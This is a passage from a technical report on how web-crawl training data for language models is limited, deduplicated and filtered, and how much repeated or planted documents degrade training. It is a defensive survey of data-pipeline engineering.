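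*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) lists the main controls on what Common Crawl fetches as host budgets, minimum centrality scores and rules for deleting old addresses. It also uses public counts of pages crawled between 2020 and 2025 to model how the crawler samples the web's domains. The model divides them into a stable core, which appears in every crawl and makes up about 40% of the pool, and a changing remainder. It estimates coverage per crawl at about 78%. A domain counts as covered even if the crawler fetched only one of its pages, so this figure doesn't show how many pages the crawler missed.

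Wasted crawl budget would probably hurt the changing part of the crawl most, because the core consists of well-linked sites that almost any crawling policy would keep. Small and new sites would disappear first. As Paris and colleagues point out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl also revisits slow-changing pages less often to leave room for new ones, which is sensible but could favour a site whose pages are always new. Nobody has published an estimate of how many good pages traps have displaced.

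### Limits on size, expansion and time

The first defence is to limit how much any one file can consume. Trafilatura's *Settings and customization*, the manual for a popular extractor, gives defaults of 20 million bytes for an input file and 30 seconds for a download. A size limit has to apply to the unpacked data, because a 5 MiB DEFLATE file can expand to about 5 gibibytes (GiB). A program that stops after unpacking 20 million bytes may need to read only the first 19 kilobytes of such a file.

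Common Crawl limits the size of each download because some addresses, such as radio streams, never stop sending data. In March 2025 it raised the limit from 1 MiB to 5 MiB. Vaughan reports the effect on pages and PDFs, and Foppiano calculated how each limit would affect the text in the 2021 collection.

| | 1 MiB limit | 5 MiB limit |
|---|---|---|
| HTML pages cut short | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| PDFs cut short | 25.7% | 6.8% |
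| Share of PDF text in shortened files | 63.1% | 30.2% |

The higher limit leaves almost every ordinary page intact but still damages many of the longest PDFs. It also lets an attacker fill more of the archive with each page. The average page in the March crawl was about 178 KiB, so a page padded to 5 MiB uses as much space as 29 average ones. If 1% of pages were that large, they would fill more than a fifth of the archive. Foppiano therefore recommends a separate rule for large PDFs rather than raising the limit again for all files.

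Time and memory need limits as well. Resiliparse, a toolkit for processing web pages, can interrupt a task that exceeds either limit, so the pipeline can skip it or retry it later. By default it checks memory use every half second, so a fast decompressor can fill a lot of memory between checks. Its least forceful form of interruption may also fail if the program is running code written in another language.

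### Isolation and safe formats

Interrupting a task doesn't always stop it. Böck (2019) reported in *clamav* that Fifield's zip files caused extreme processor use in the ClamAV virus scanner, and that interrupting the scan did not end the work when the scanner ran as a background service. A safer design runs each parser in a separate process that the operating system can kill, with a hard memory limit and no access to the network, passwords or finished data. This isolation also limits the damage if a file triggers code execution.

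Developers can remove much of that danger by refusing pickle files and storing text in formats that hold only data, such as JSON or Parquet. The Parquet flaw shows why they should still isolate the software that reads these files and keep it up to date.

The system can next check the contents. A schema check confirms that each record has the expected fields and types, and an encoding check can flag pages with too many invalid bytes or replacement symbols. Even a simple file-type check can catch many bad files. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which built a training set from PDFs, tried to download 303 million truncated files again. It retrieved 162 million, but 25 million of those failed the file-type check.

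### Quarantine and counts

When a record fails these checks or crashes a parser, the pipeline should move it to quarantine, a separate store for later inspection, and continue with the rest of the batch. One retry is reasonable in case the cause was temporary, but unlimited retries would let a single file occupy a worker indefinitely.

The pipeline should also count the documents it drops, by website, file type, language and reason, and treat a file that opens but yields no text as a failure. It should count the lost tokens too where the developer can estimate them, since Foppiano's 23% of PDFs held 63% of the text. A sudden rise in losses from one source may point to an attack, a changed page layout or a bug in the parser, and an engineer can inspect the quarantined files to find out which.

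Such counts can lead to repairs. Common Crawl labels shortened files with a reason, such as size, time or a lost connection, and the FinePDFs team used these labels to decide which files to download again. The PDF Association, an industry group, says its article on shortened PDFs prompted Common Crawl to raise the limit. Repairs work best soon after the loss. The FinePDFs team could no longer retrieve nearly half of the files it wanted, and its success rate was much lower for older crawls.

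## How much do repeated documents harm a model?

A document that parses cleanly can still harm a model if it appears many times in the training data. Training four times on a whole collection works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. But if a tenth of the training tokens come from a few thousand documents, each copied more than a hundred times, the developer can lose the benefit of a third of the compute. These figures come from experiments in which researchers deliberately repeated ordinary text.

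### Damage at a fixed share of repeats

Chudnovsky and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a set of educational web pages that its makers had already deduplicated. In each contaminated run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that each appeared R times, where R is the repeat count. The copies were exact, and the team shuffled them at random among the other documents. For a run of T tokens, the number of unique tokens in the pool is

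pool size = 0.1 × T / R

Raising the repeat count R therefore keeps repeated text at 10% of the training data but draws it from fewer documents. That 10% could be 1% of the data repeated ten times, or 0.01% repeated a thousand times. The compute stays the same, so any difference in held-out loss comes from the repeat count.

Most developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of compute start from the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The team trained models of every size for that length, and also trained the smaller ones for between a quarter and four times that length. They repeated documents up to 20,000 times.

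At every model size, held-out loss was highest when documents were repeated a moderate number of times. The worst setting raised it by 1.0% to 4.2% over the clean run, with a median of 3.1%. Repeating a large pool of documents a few times did less damage, as did repeating a tiny pool thousands of times, although loss at the highest repeat count was typically still about 1% above the clean run's.

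### From loss to wasted compute

A rise of 3% sounds minor, but it is expensive to undo. Chudnovsky and colleagues express the cost as

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*(L) / C

where C is the contaminated run's compute, L is its held-out loss, and C*(L) is the compute a clean run would need to reach L. To find C*(L), they fitted a curve to six clean runs, one for each model size:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

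The first term is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, and the second is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce.

The 344-million-parameter model trained on 20 × 344 million = 6.88 billion tokens, so C = 6 × N × T comes to about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that value the second term is 0.564, and the clean loss is 2.929. A 3% rise takes the loss to 3.017, which is 0.652 above the floor. Solving the curve for compute gives

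C*(L) / C = (0.564 / 0.652)^(1/0.317) ≈ 0.63

A clean run could have reached the same loss with 63% of the compute, so the contaminated run wasted 37%. The team puts the waste in this model's worst case at 33%, which corresponds to a rise in loss of about 2.6%.

A 3% rise in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute, for two reasons. First, 81% of the clean loss is a floor that compute can't reduce, so a 3% rise in the total is a 16% rise in the part it can reduce. Second, doubling compute cuts that part by only about 20%.

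If the repeated tokens had only replaced useful ones, the waste would have been about 10%, equal to their share of the data. The rest of the 33% comes from the repeated tokens interfering with what the model learned from the other 90%.

The table gives the team's worst case for each model size at the standard training length. The last column is the rise in loss that their fitted curve implies.

| Parameters | Compute wasted | Implied rise in loss |
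|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% | 3.5% |
| 48 million | 19% | 3.1% |
| 63 million | 21% | 3.2% |
| 93 million | 21% | 2.7% |
| 153 million | 26% | 2.9% |
| 344 million | 33% | 2.6% |

The wasted compute grows with model size even though the rise in loss, if anything, shrinks. Larger models are closer to the lowest achievable loss, where each further improvement takes more compute, so the same percentage rise in loss wastes more compute. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, also found that loss rises less in larger models when the data grows in step with model size. They drew half the training tokens from documents repeated eight times. On web text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte (loss per byte of text rather than per token) at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion.

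The 33% is a rough estimate. Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting only once and fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to six points. The curve matches those points to within about 0.015, and an error of that size would put the true figure anywhere from 28% to 38%. They are more confident in the peak at middling repeat counts.

### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, had found the same kind of peak and explained it with some simple arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0, and one with 400 million about 2.2. Text that a model has memorised completely has a loss of zero. Suppose that 10% of the training tokens are repeats, and that the larger model memorises them at the price of becoming as weak as the smaller one on everything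 else. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

That is lower than 2.0, and training lowers the average by any available means. The model's training score can improve while its general abilities get worse.

Repeated documents do the most damage at intermediate repeat counts, when the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. If a large pool repeats only twice, the model has neither the capacity nor enough exposure to memorise it. If a tiny pool repeats thousands of times, the model memorises it but uses little capacity.

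Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in linear regression, a much simpler system that predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. Here the outcome depends on some features that are in the data and others that aren't. For example, a house's price might depend on its floor area, age and view, but nobody recorded the view. Across many different houses, the effects of good and bad views roughly cancel out. But if one house with a superb view appears a hundred times, the effect of its view no longer cancels out, and fitting its high price distorts the weights on floor area and age.

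In the equations, r copies of an example give it r times the weight in the fit but r² times the variance from its hidden features, so a hundred copies have a quite different effect from a hundred similar but independent examples. The distortion is small when there are few copies, and also when there are many copies of only a few examples, because the regression then fits those examples exactly, which fixes only a few of its adjustable weights. The distortion peaks between these extremes, where there are enough repeated examples to affect most of the weights and enough copies of each to dominate them. The team's simulations matched the equations, which suggests that the peak doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. However, Chudnovsky and colleagues call the regression a toy model and don't use it to predict how much damage a real model would suffer.

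### The worst repeat count falls as models grow

A larger model can memorise a larger pool, so its worst case involves more documents and fewer copies of each. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 155 copies of 4.5 million tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues summarise the trend as

worst repeat count ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

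so that ten times as many parameters means about a ninth as many copies. The length of training made little difference.

The team warns against using the formula for much larger models. The worst-case pool grows faster than the number of training tokens, so at about 60 billion parameters it would no longer fit into the 10% reserved for it. The formula then gives less than one copy of each document, which is impossible. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the smaller Olmo 3, the formula gives about eight copies, but that model is 20 times larger than any the team tested. The trend supports eight copies as the worst case less strongly than it supports the conclusion that the capacity to memorise grows quickly with model size.

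### Why four passes can be nearly free

Two older studies appear to disagree about how much repetition harms a model. Hernandez and colleagues found severe damage from repeating a small part of the data. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed like one with 400 million.

Repeated data did the most damage to copying, which models rely on when a name or phrase recurs in a text. The copying test used the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel repeated 11 times in a row. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, at the most harmful repeat count, models performed on ordinary text as if they were at most 15% smaller, but some performed on the copying test as if they had a third of their parameters. Repetition also weakened induction heads, the internal components that find an earlier occurrence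 of the current token and predict that the text will continue as it did before. Some damage outlasted further training. A model trained first on 90% repeated text and then on Python code did worse on the code than a model trained on it from scratch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole training set instead, in more than 400 runs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They estimated how much fresh text the repeated text was worth:

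effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth about as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, but sixteen are worth only about 10.5U. By this formula, no number of passes can be worth more than 16U.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern very different amounts of repetition. Chai and Xiong put both on one scale:

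z = (R − 1) × N / U

R is now the number of times the model trains on each repeated token, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens in the repeated text. A model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter in four passes has five unique tokens per parameter, so z = 3 / 5 = 0.6. In their experiments, this much repetition raised the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte, which is close to zero. In the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, the repeated part was 100 million tokens, so z = 99 × 800 million / 100 million, or about 790.

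The scale explains why four passes over the whole dataset and a hundred passes over a small part of it have such different effects, but it doesn't give the exact damage in the second case. Chai and Xiong found that their formula for repeating the whole set overstates the damage from repeating only a part by about four times, and they tested partial repetition only up to 32 copies.

Four passes isn't a universal limit either. Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same billion unique tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about four for one with 2 billion. Further passes made the models worse, which the formula by Muennighoff and colleagues can't represent.

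Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected this by adding a separate penalty for repetition. They found that each extra pass did more damage than the one before, and that larger models degraded sooner. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, was a partial remedy. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the penalty by about 70%. They tested this by repeating the whole training set, so it may help less when a small pool of documents is repeated hundreds of times.

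### Different words, same meaning

Deduplication mostly compares wording, so it can miss two documents that make the same points in different words or languages. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such pairs act more like exact copies as models become more capable.

The researchers took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions of each. Some were translations into Chinese, French or German, and others had swapped characters, missing words or odd capital letters. They then calculated each version's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would adjust the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so training on the translation would partly repeat the effect of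 training on the original. The experiment didn't include paraphrases, but the theory covers them too. They seem likely to behave the same way, since a paraphrase is usually closer to the original than a translation is.

The team also measured how common such pairs are. They converted about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar meanings. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. This distance always shrinks as a sample grows. It shrank at a steady, predictable rate in samples of up to about a million documents, but much faster above ten million. In 44 million documents written entirely by language models, the faster decline began in samples about a tenth as large. Large training sets therefore contain more near-repetition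 than small samples suggest, and the extra repetition appears at smaller sizes in machine-written text.

To estimate what this costs, Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective sample size, the number of independent documents that would teach the model as much:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them (assuming all are equally common), and ρ measures how similar the gradients are for two texts with the same meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a set has a million documents but only 500,000 distinct meanings. The set is equivalent to about 833,000 independent documents for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 357,000 for a strong one with ρ = 0.9.

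The evidence that this redundancy harms training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise translations well, so they used exact copies as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely affected the smallest models but did more harm as model size grew. The largest models also trained on ten times as much text as the smallest, so their training repeated each document ten times as often, which explains part of the difference regardless of how well they recognise meaning.

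A developer's small proxy runs may show no problem even when the main run will. Kazdan and colleagues offer a partial check, which estimates K from the average distance between neighbouring embeddings in a sample of the training data. Using this estimate, they predicted the final loss with an average error of 0.9%, compared with 0.8% using the true K. They tested the method only on exact copies, and developers would have to calibrate it before using it for translations and other loose matches.

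### What an attacker would have to achieve

For the 33% figure to apply, an attacker would have to supply about 10% of the training tokens. In Olmo 3's mix, that is 593 billion tokens, or roughly 700 million pages of average length. Planted comments could supply at most about 0.11%. An attacker publishing their own pages would need about as many pages as 4 million ordinary websites contribute to a crawl.

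Repeated documents do much less harm when they make up a smaller share of the training data. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, repeats making up 10% of the tokens could halve a model's effective size, while repeats making up 3% reduced it by at most 15%. Neither they nor Chudnovsky and colleagues report results for shares below 3%.

The copies would also have to survive deduplication. If an attacker planted 155 copies of each page and managed to fill 10% of the data, removing the extra copies would cut that share to less than 0.1% and end the repetition that causes the damage. Rewording or translating each copy could get more of them past deduplication, but the model would then be less likely to memorise any one version, and the losses measured for exact copies would no longer apply.

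Even an attacker who got the copies into the training data would have little control over the order in which the model trains on them. Chai and Xiong found that repeating the same block of data many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. Developers who shuffle their data thoroughly avoid this extra harm.

An insider faces none of these obstacles and wouldn't need to plant junk. Developers often repeat their best sources on purpose, and the mixing settings determine how many times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, so a setting that repeated them 250 times would bring them to about 10%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, z for the repeated text would be over 700, close to the value in the experiment that halved a model's effective size. Olmo 3's training run is far longer than the experiment's, so the damage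 might differ. A typing error in that setting could have the same result. Deduplication runs before the mixing step, so it can't catch either problem. Developers should therefore also count the copies of each document in the finished mix before training.

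## How are duplicates found and removed?

Developers remove duplicates in several passes. The pass that needs the least computation finds identical documents, and the one that needs the most uses a neural network to compare meanings. Together the passes often delete more than half of a web crawl. When a crawl is flooded with copies, they remove the identical ones and some of the altered ones, but miss nearly all paraphrases.

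Comparing every document with every other isn't practical. *Olmo 3* had 12.8 billion documents left after exact deduplication. They form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take a computer 2,600 years to check at a billion pairs a second. The methods below therefore reduce each document to something short that a computer can sort or look up.

### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, called a hash. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do. The pipeline hashes each document and keeps one per hash.

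*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English dataset that the Chinese company Meituan built from twelve years of Common Crawl. Exact hashing cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of all the remaining documents need only about 1.3 terabytes. JD.com's engineers report in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) that most of the source code duplicates they removed were identical files, which exact hashing catches.

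Exact hashing stops a flood of identical pages, however large, but two copies of a page with different dates in the header both survive.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter uses even less memory, because it stores neither texts nor hashes. It is a row of m bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program applies k hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, it looks at the same k positions. If any bit is 0, the item is new. If all are 1, the program treats the item as a repeat.

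The filter never misses an item it has stored, but it can mistake a new item for an old one if other items have set all the same bits. After n items, the chance of this is about

p = (1 − e^(−k × n / m))^k

A Bloom filter with the best number of hash functions needs about 14 bits per item for a false-match rate of one in a thousand. Pipelines often store n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) instead of whole documents, and delete text if most of its n-grams are already in the filter.

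*FLUX* (2026) tested a duplicate filter at six false-match rates on two combined crawls. The filter kept the same 944 gigabytes of text at rates of one in a million and one in a thousand, but the higher rate cut the running time from 54 minutes to 42. When the rate was set too high, the filter began to delete unique text.

These rates hold only if the developer has estimated the number of n-grams correctly. If a filter built for a false-match rate of 0.1% receives twice as many n-grams as planned, the formula gives a rate of 5.6%. A large volume of non-repeating junk could therefore make an undersized filter delete good text. Developers can prevent this by tracking how full the filter is.

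### MinHash

MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording. It is the standard method for web text, and it works in four steps.

1. Split each document into overlapping 5-grams. The similarity s of two documents is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either.
2. Apply a hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keep only the smallest result. Across two documents, every distinct 5-gram is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two documents get the same minimum only if that 5-gram is one they share, so the probability of agreement is s.
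3. Repeat this with other hash functions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used 112, which reduces each document to 112 numbers.
4. Divide the numbers into bands, here 14 bands of 8, and treat two documents as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band. The computer finds these matches by sorting the documents band by band, a technique called locality-sensitive hashing.

The detection probability follows from step 2. Two documents agree on all r numbers in a band with probability s^r, and so differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r. They differ in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that they match in at least one band is therefore

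P(detected) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The table compares FineWeb's setting with a more expensive one from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

| Similarity s | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Both settings aim to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. RefinedWeb's setting separates pairs above and below that threshold more sharply, but it needs 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112. FineWeb accepts more uncertainty near the threshold in order to compute fewer hashes, and recent projects such as *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a set of Portuguese language models, still use its 14 bands of 8 hashes.

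The pipeline then groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other.

Some developers check the matches before deleting anything. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a large open model whose pipeline uses MinHash only to find candidate duplicates. The pipeline then counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. It sometimes skips this check for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters to save time.

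### Altered copies and paraphrases

MinHash is good at finding pages that differ only in a header or a name, such as licences and stock spam text. It is much weaker when the changes are spread through the document, because every changed word affects up to five 5-grams. If a copy has a fraction c of its words replaced at random, the share of its 5-grams that survive is q = (1 − c)^5, and its similarity to the original is

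s = q / (2 − q)

When 1% of the words are replaced, s is 0.91 and FineWeb's setting catches the copy almost every time. When 5% are replaced, s falls to 0.63 and the setting catches 30% of copies. When 10% are replaced, it catches only about one copy in 75.

A flood of altered copies is easier to catch than a single one, because each copy only has to match one of the others. Suppose that two-thirds of the 5-grams on every page come from a shared template and the rest are unique to the page. Any two pages then have a similarity of 0.5 and match 5% of the time. In a flood of many thousands, though, a page will almost always find a match if all eight numbers in one of its bands come from the template. The chance of that is

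1 − (1 − (2/3)^8)^14 ≈ 43%

More than half of the flood would still get through.

MinHash misses almost all full paraphrases. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) had three language models paraphrase 100-token passages. GPT-4o's paraphrases stayed closest to the originals, keeping about 30% of their 4-grams on average. That corresponds to a similarity of about 0.18, at which MinHash would match roughly one pair in 70,000.

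Missed copies harm a model only if it learns from them as repeats. Shilov and colleagues tested this by further training four small models on text containing made-up passages and altered versions of them. They then measured how reliably an outsider could tell from a model's predictions that it had trained on a passage. By this measure, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy in the two models for which they give figures. A paraphrase had only 13% to 34%, and most of that seemed to come from the words it shared with the original.

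Lightly altered copies are harder for deduplication to deal with because MinHash misses many of them and models still memorise them. Shilov and colleagues measured memorisation of particular passages, not general ability, and they caution that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch.

### Suffix arrays for repeated passages

Methods that compare whole documents miss a passage that recurs in otherwise different pages, such as a cookie notice. A suffix array finds these passages. To build one, a program joins all the documents into one text, lists every position in it, and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that follows. In "to be or not to be", this puts the two positions where "to be" starts side by side. A single pass comparing neighbours then finds every repeated passage above a chosen length.

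The list needs an entry for every byte of text. For a terabyte of text, each entry takes at least five bytes, so the list is at least five times the size of the text. Removing passages can also leave a document that no longer makes sense.

A common rule removes exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, but a few scattered edits to a copy can leave no matching run that long. Shilov and colleagues searched for such copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token training set whose makers had already removed near-duplicates within and between its sources, as *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. For 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, the team estimated that each also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits. Even after the 50-token rule, about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each sequence would remain.

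One source of these duplicates was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, all written from the same template with only the name and a few facts changed. None of the duplicates came from an attack.

### Matching by meaning

The most compute-intensive method uses a neural network to compute an embedding of every document, and treats documents with very similar embeddings as duplicates. In CuraWeb, this step found many pages that MinHash had missed, such as salary calculators for different states and reference pages for different colour codes. Some clusters of pages built from the same template contained hundreds of thousands of documents.

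The drawback is false matches. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of documents with similarity scores between 0.90 and 1 were really duplicates. It judged 37.5% of the matches false even at scores of 0.99 and above, and 54.5% false between 0.95 and 0.96, just above a common cut-off. Technical documents are especially likely to be falsely matched because they share so much vocabulary.

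Li and colleagues therefore use a points system. Each match adds 2 to 8 points to a document's score, depending on how close the match is. The pipeline deletes the document only if its total passes 10, so a single match is never enough. This cut the share of false matches to 28% in the top range and from 85% to 44% in the lowest.

The step removed 1.55 billion documents. If 22% to 44% of those removals were mistakes, the range Li and colleagues measured, it still wrongly deleted 340 to 690 million documents. But models trained without this step scored lower, so the templated pages seem to have done more harm than the wrongful deletions.

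### How much each step removes

The two most detailed recent accounts give these figures:

| Step | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing, CuraWeb | 184.9 billion documents | 41.4 billion | 78% |
| Exact hashing, Beam | 245 billion pages | 97 billion | 60% |
| Near-duplicates, CuraWeb | 23.3 billion documents | 8.0 billion | 66% |
| Near-duplicates, Beam | 111.0 trillion tokens | 52.7 trillion | 53% |
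| Matching by meaning, CuraWeb | 8.0 billion documents | 6.4 billion | 19% |

CuraWeb filtered its documents between exact hashing and MinHash, so the set that entered MinHash was not exactly the set that exact hashing left. In Beam, near-duplicate removal took out 53% of the tokens in general English text and 36% in mathematics.

### Does deduplication improve models?

Deduplication usually improves models, although removing more duplicates isn't always better. In RefinedWeb, a MinHash setting that needed less compute removed fewer duplicates and produced worse models. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of text in each of several languages, with and without deduplication. Deduplication generally helped, but the gain varied a lot between languages.

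*DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the DCLM training set, however, reports no visible harm to models from leaving many duplicates in the data. Its team divided the data into 100 parts, or shards, and removed duplicates only within each shard. The researchers suggest that only large numbers of duplicates do damage, or that removing every duplicate also throws out too many good documents.

Sharding does reduce the very largest clusters. A page with 100,000 copies ends up with at most 100, one per shard. But it does much less against moderate repetition. If the copies fall into shards at random, a page with R copies keeps about

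100 × (1 − 0.99^R)

of them. At 155 copies, the most harmful repeat count for the largest model that Chudnovsky and colleagues tested, about 79 would remain. Sharding is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who plants a moderate number of copies of many different pages.

### Why deduplicating across all crawls can hurt

In 2024 the FineWeb team found that removing duplicates within each of its 96 crawls improved its model more than removing them across all the crawls, which the team had expected to work best. To deduplicate across crawls, the researchers worked from the newest crawl to the oldest and deleted any document that matched one in a newer crawl. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but a model trained on a 350-billion-token sample of the result did little better than one trained on the data before deduplication. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20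 trillion tokens and clearly improved the model's scores.

To find out why, the team looked at a 2013 crawl that had lost 90% of its text in deduplication against all the newer crawls. They trained one model on the remaining 10% and another on the deleted text, after removing the duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The remaining text had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords.

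The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online, so they appear in crawl after crawl, while junk pages often disappear. Suppose a crawl archive covers a million good pages that each appear in ten crawls and a million junk pages that each appear in one. Junk makes up 9% of the documents. Keeping one copy of each page raises that to 50%, because it removes the extra weight that good pages got from being copied.

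The team also tried four lighter ways to remove duplicates across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address. All four produced worse models than deduplicating each crawl separately.

The FineWeb team points out a weakness in the test, which is that a small sample hides repetition. If 100 crawls were identical, a sample of 350 billion tokens from the 20 trillion would contain each document less than twice on average, while the full set would contain it 100 times. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of keeping extra copies of good pages but little of the harm from training on them repeatedly.

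Later work supports the explanation, but not the conclusion that developers should leave duplicates between crawls. FineWeb2 removed duplicates across all crawls in each language, recorded how many copies of each document it had found, and used those counts to decide which documents to repeat. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference. *Olmo 3* also treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but its pipeline discards the counts and uses quality scores to choose what to repeat. Beam's developers do much the same, with a limit of about two repeats for web text.

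Other projects still remove near-duplicates one crawl at a time. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) removed exact copies across 101 crawls but near-duplicates only within each crawl. This approach can leave many copies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used it to build a collection of state media articles with 79 million in English. Keeping only the latest version of each web address reduces those to 21 million, which means the collection has almost four copies of each article on average.

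If a pipeline deduplicates each crawl separately, a junk page that stays online for years enters the data once per crawl. If the pipeline repeats pages according to how many copies they had, an attacker can give a page more weight by publishing more copies. Removing all duplicates and then repeating only documents with high quality scores avoids both problems, unless the attacker's pages also score well.

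### When planted copies replace the real page

An attacker can exploit deduplication because whether a document is kept depends on the other documents in the dataset. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who plant near-copies of a document to find out whether it was in a training set. Some pipelines delete every member of a duplicate group, so a single planted copy is enough to remove the original. If a pipeline instead keeps one of two exact copies at random, the planted copy survives half the time.

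Planting more near-duplicates makes the original more likely to be removed. Debenedetti and colleagues built groups of images that each resembled the original but not one another. If a pipeline clusters the original with nine such images and keeps one at random, the original has a one in ten chance of being kept.

The experiments were mostly on images and concerned privacy, but the same rules decide whether a genuine web page survives. Developers choose the surviving copy in several ways:

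- **At random.** FineWeb does this, so every planted copy lowers the original's chances.
- **The newest.** Olmo 3 does this, as does the team behind *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), which kept less than 20% of its pages from around 2020. A planted copy wins if the crawler fetched it last, though a later visit to the genuine page reverses that.
- **The oldest.** Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, compare each new month of Turkish text with everything already collected. This protects established pages from later copies, but it also rejects corrected versions.
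- **The highest ranked.** The Reflection Team rank copies by source and then by quality. For identical code files, they prefer the project with more stars and forks, which are public signs of popularity on code-sharing sites. An attacker then has to outrank the original, and fake stars might be enough for an obscure project.

Ranking copies by source is probably the safest choice, since a new website can't easily gain a trusted site's position in the ranking. Deleting every copy is the most dangerous choice.

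However, this attack is an inefficient way to make a model worse overall. The attacker needs at least one copy for every document they want to remove, so displacing 1% of the 9.8 billion documents in Olmo 3's near-deduplicated pool would take about 98 million planted pages. Unless the pipeline deletes every copy, each planted page that is kept in place of an original must also contain most of the original's text, so the model still learns most of what it would have learned. The attack makes more sense against a small set of rare documents.

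### Limits per source and template

Capping how much text can come from one website or template would contain a flood of pages even when they look different enough to escape deduplication. IRLbot's page budgets did this for websites during crawling. The closest equivalent for templates is CuraWeb, in which Li and colleagues sort documents into about 49,000 groups by meaning and make those in crowded groups less likely to be selected. The diversity score from this grouping counts for 40% of a document's weight, and quality counts for the other 60%.

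The penalty lowers each page's chance of selection but doesn't limit the total. If it halves the chance for 100,000 templated pages, they still get as much space as 50,000 ordinary ones. A fixed limit would hold no matter how many pages the attacker published. It would also cut useful collections such as the articles on French communes, so developers would have to exempt sources they trust.

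## How much do random noise and gibberish harm a model?

Random noise usually does little harm beyond wasting the compute used to process it, so it is less harmful than the same amount of repeated text. In some experiments, however, noise made training fail, mostly when there was far more of it than a filtered web crawl is likely to contain. In all the experiments, researchers mixed random tokens into clean text as a stand-in for web gibberish, such as broken encodings and long strings of hash codes, and none simulated an attacker.

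### A small rise in loss

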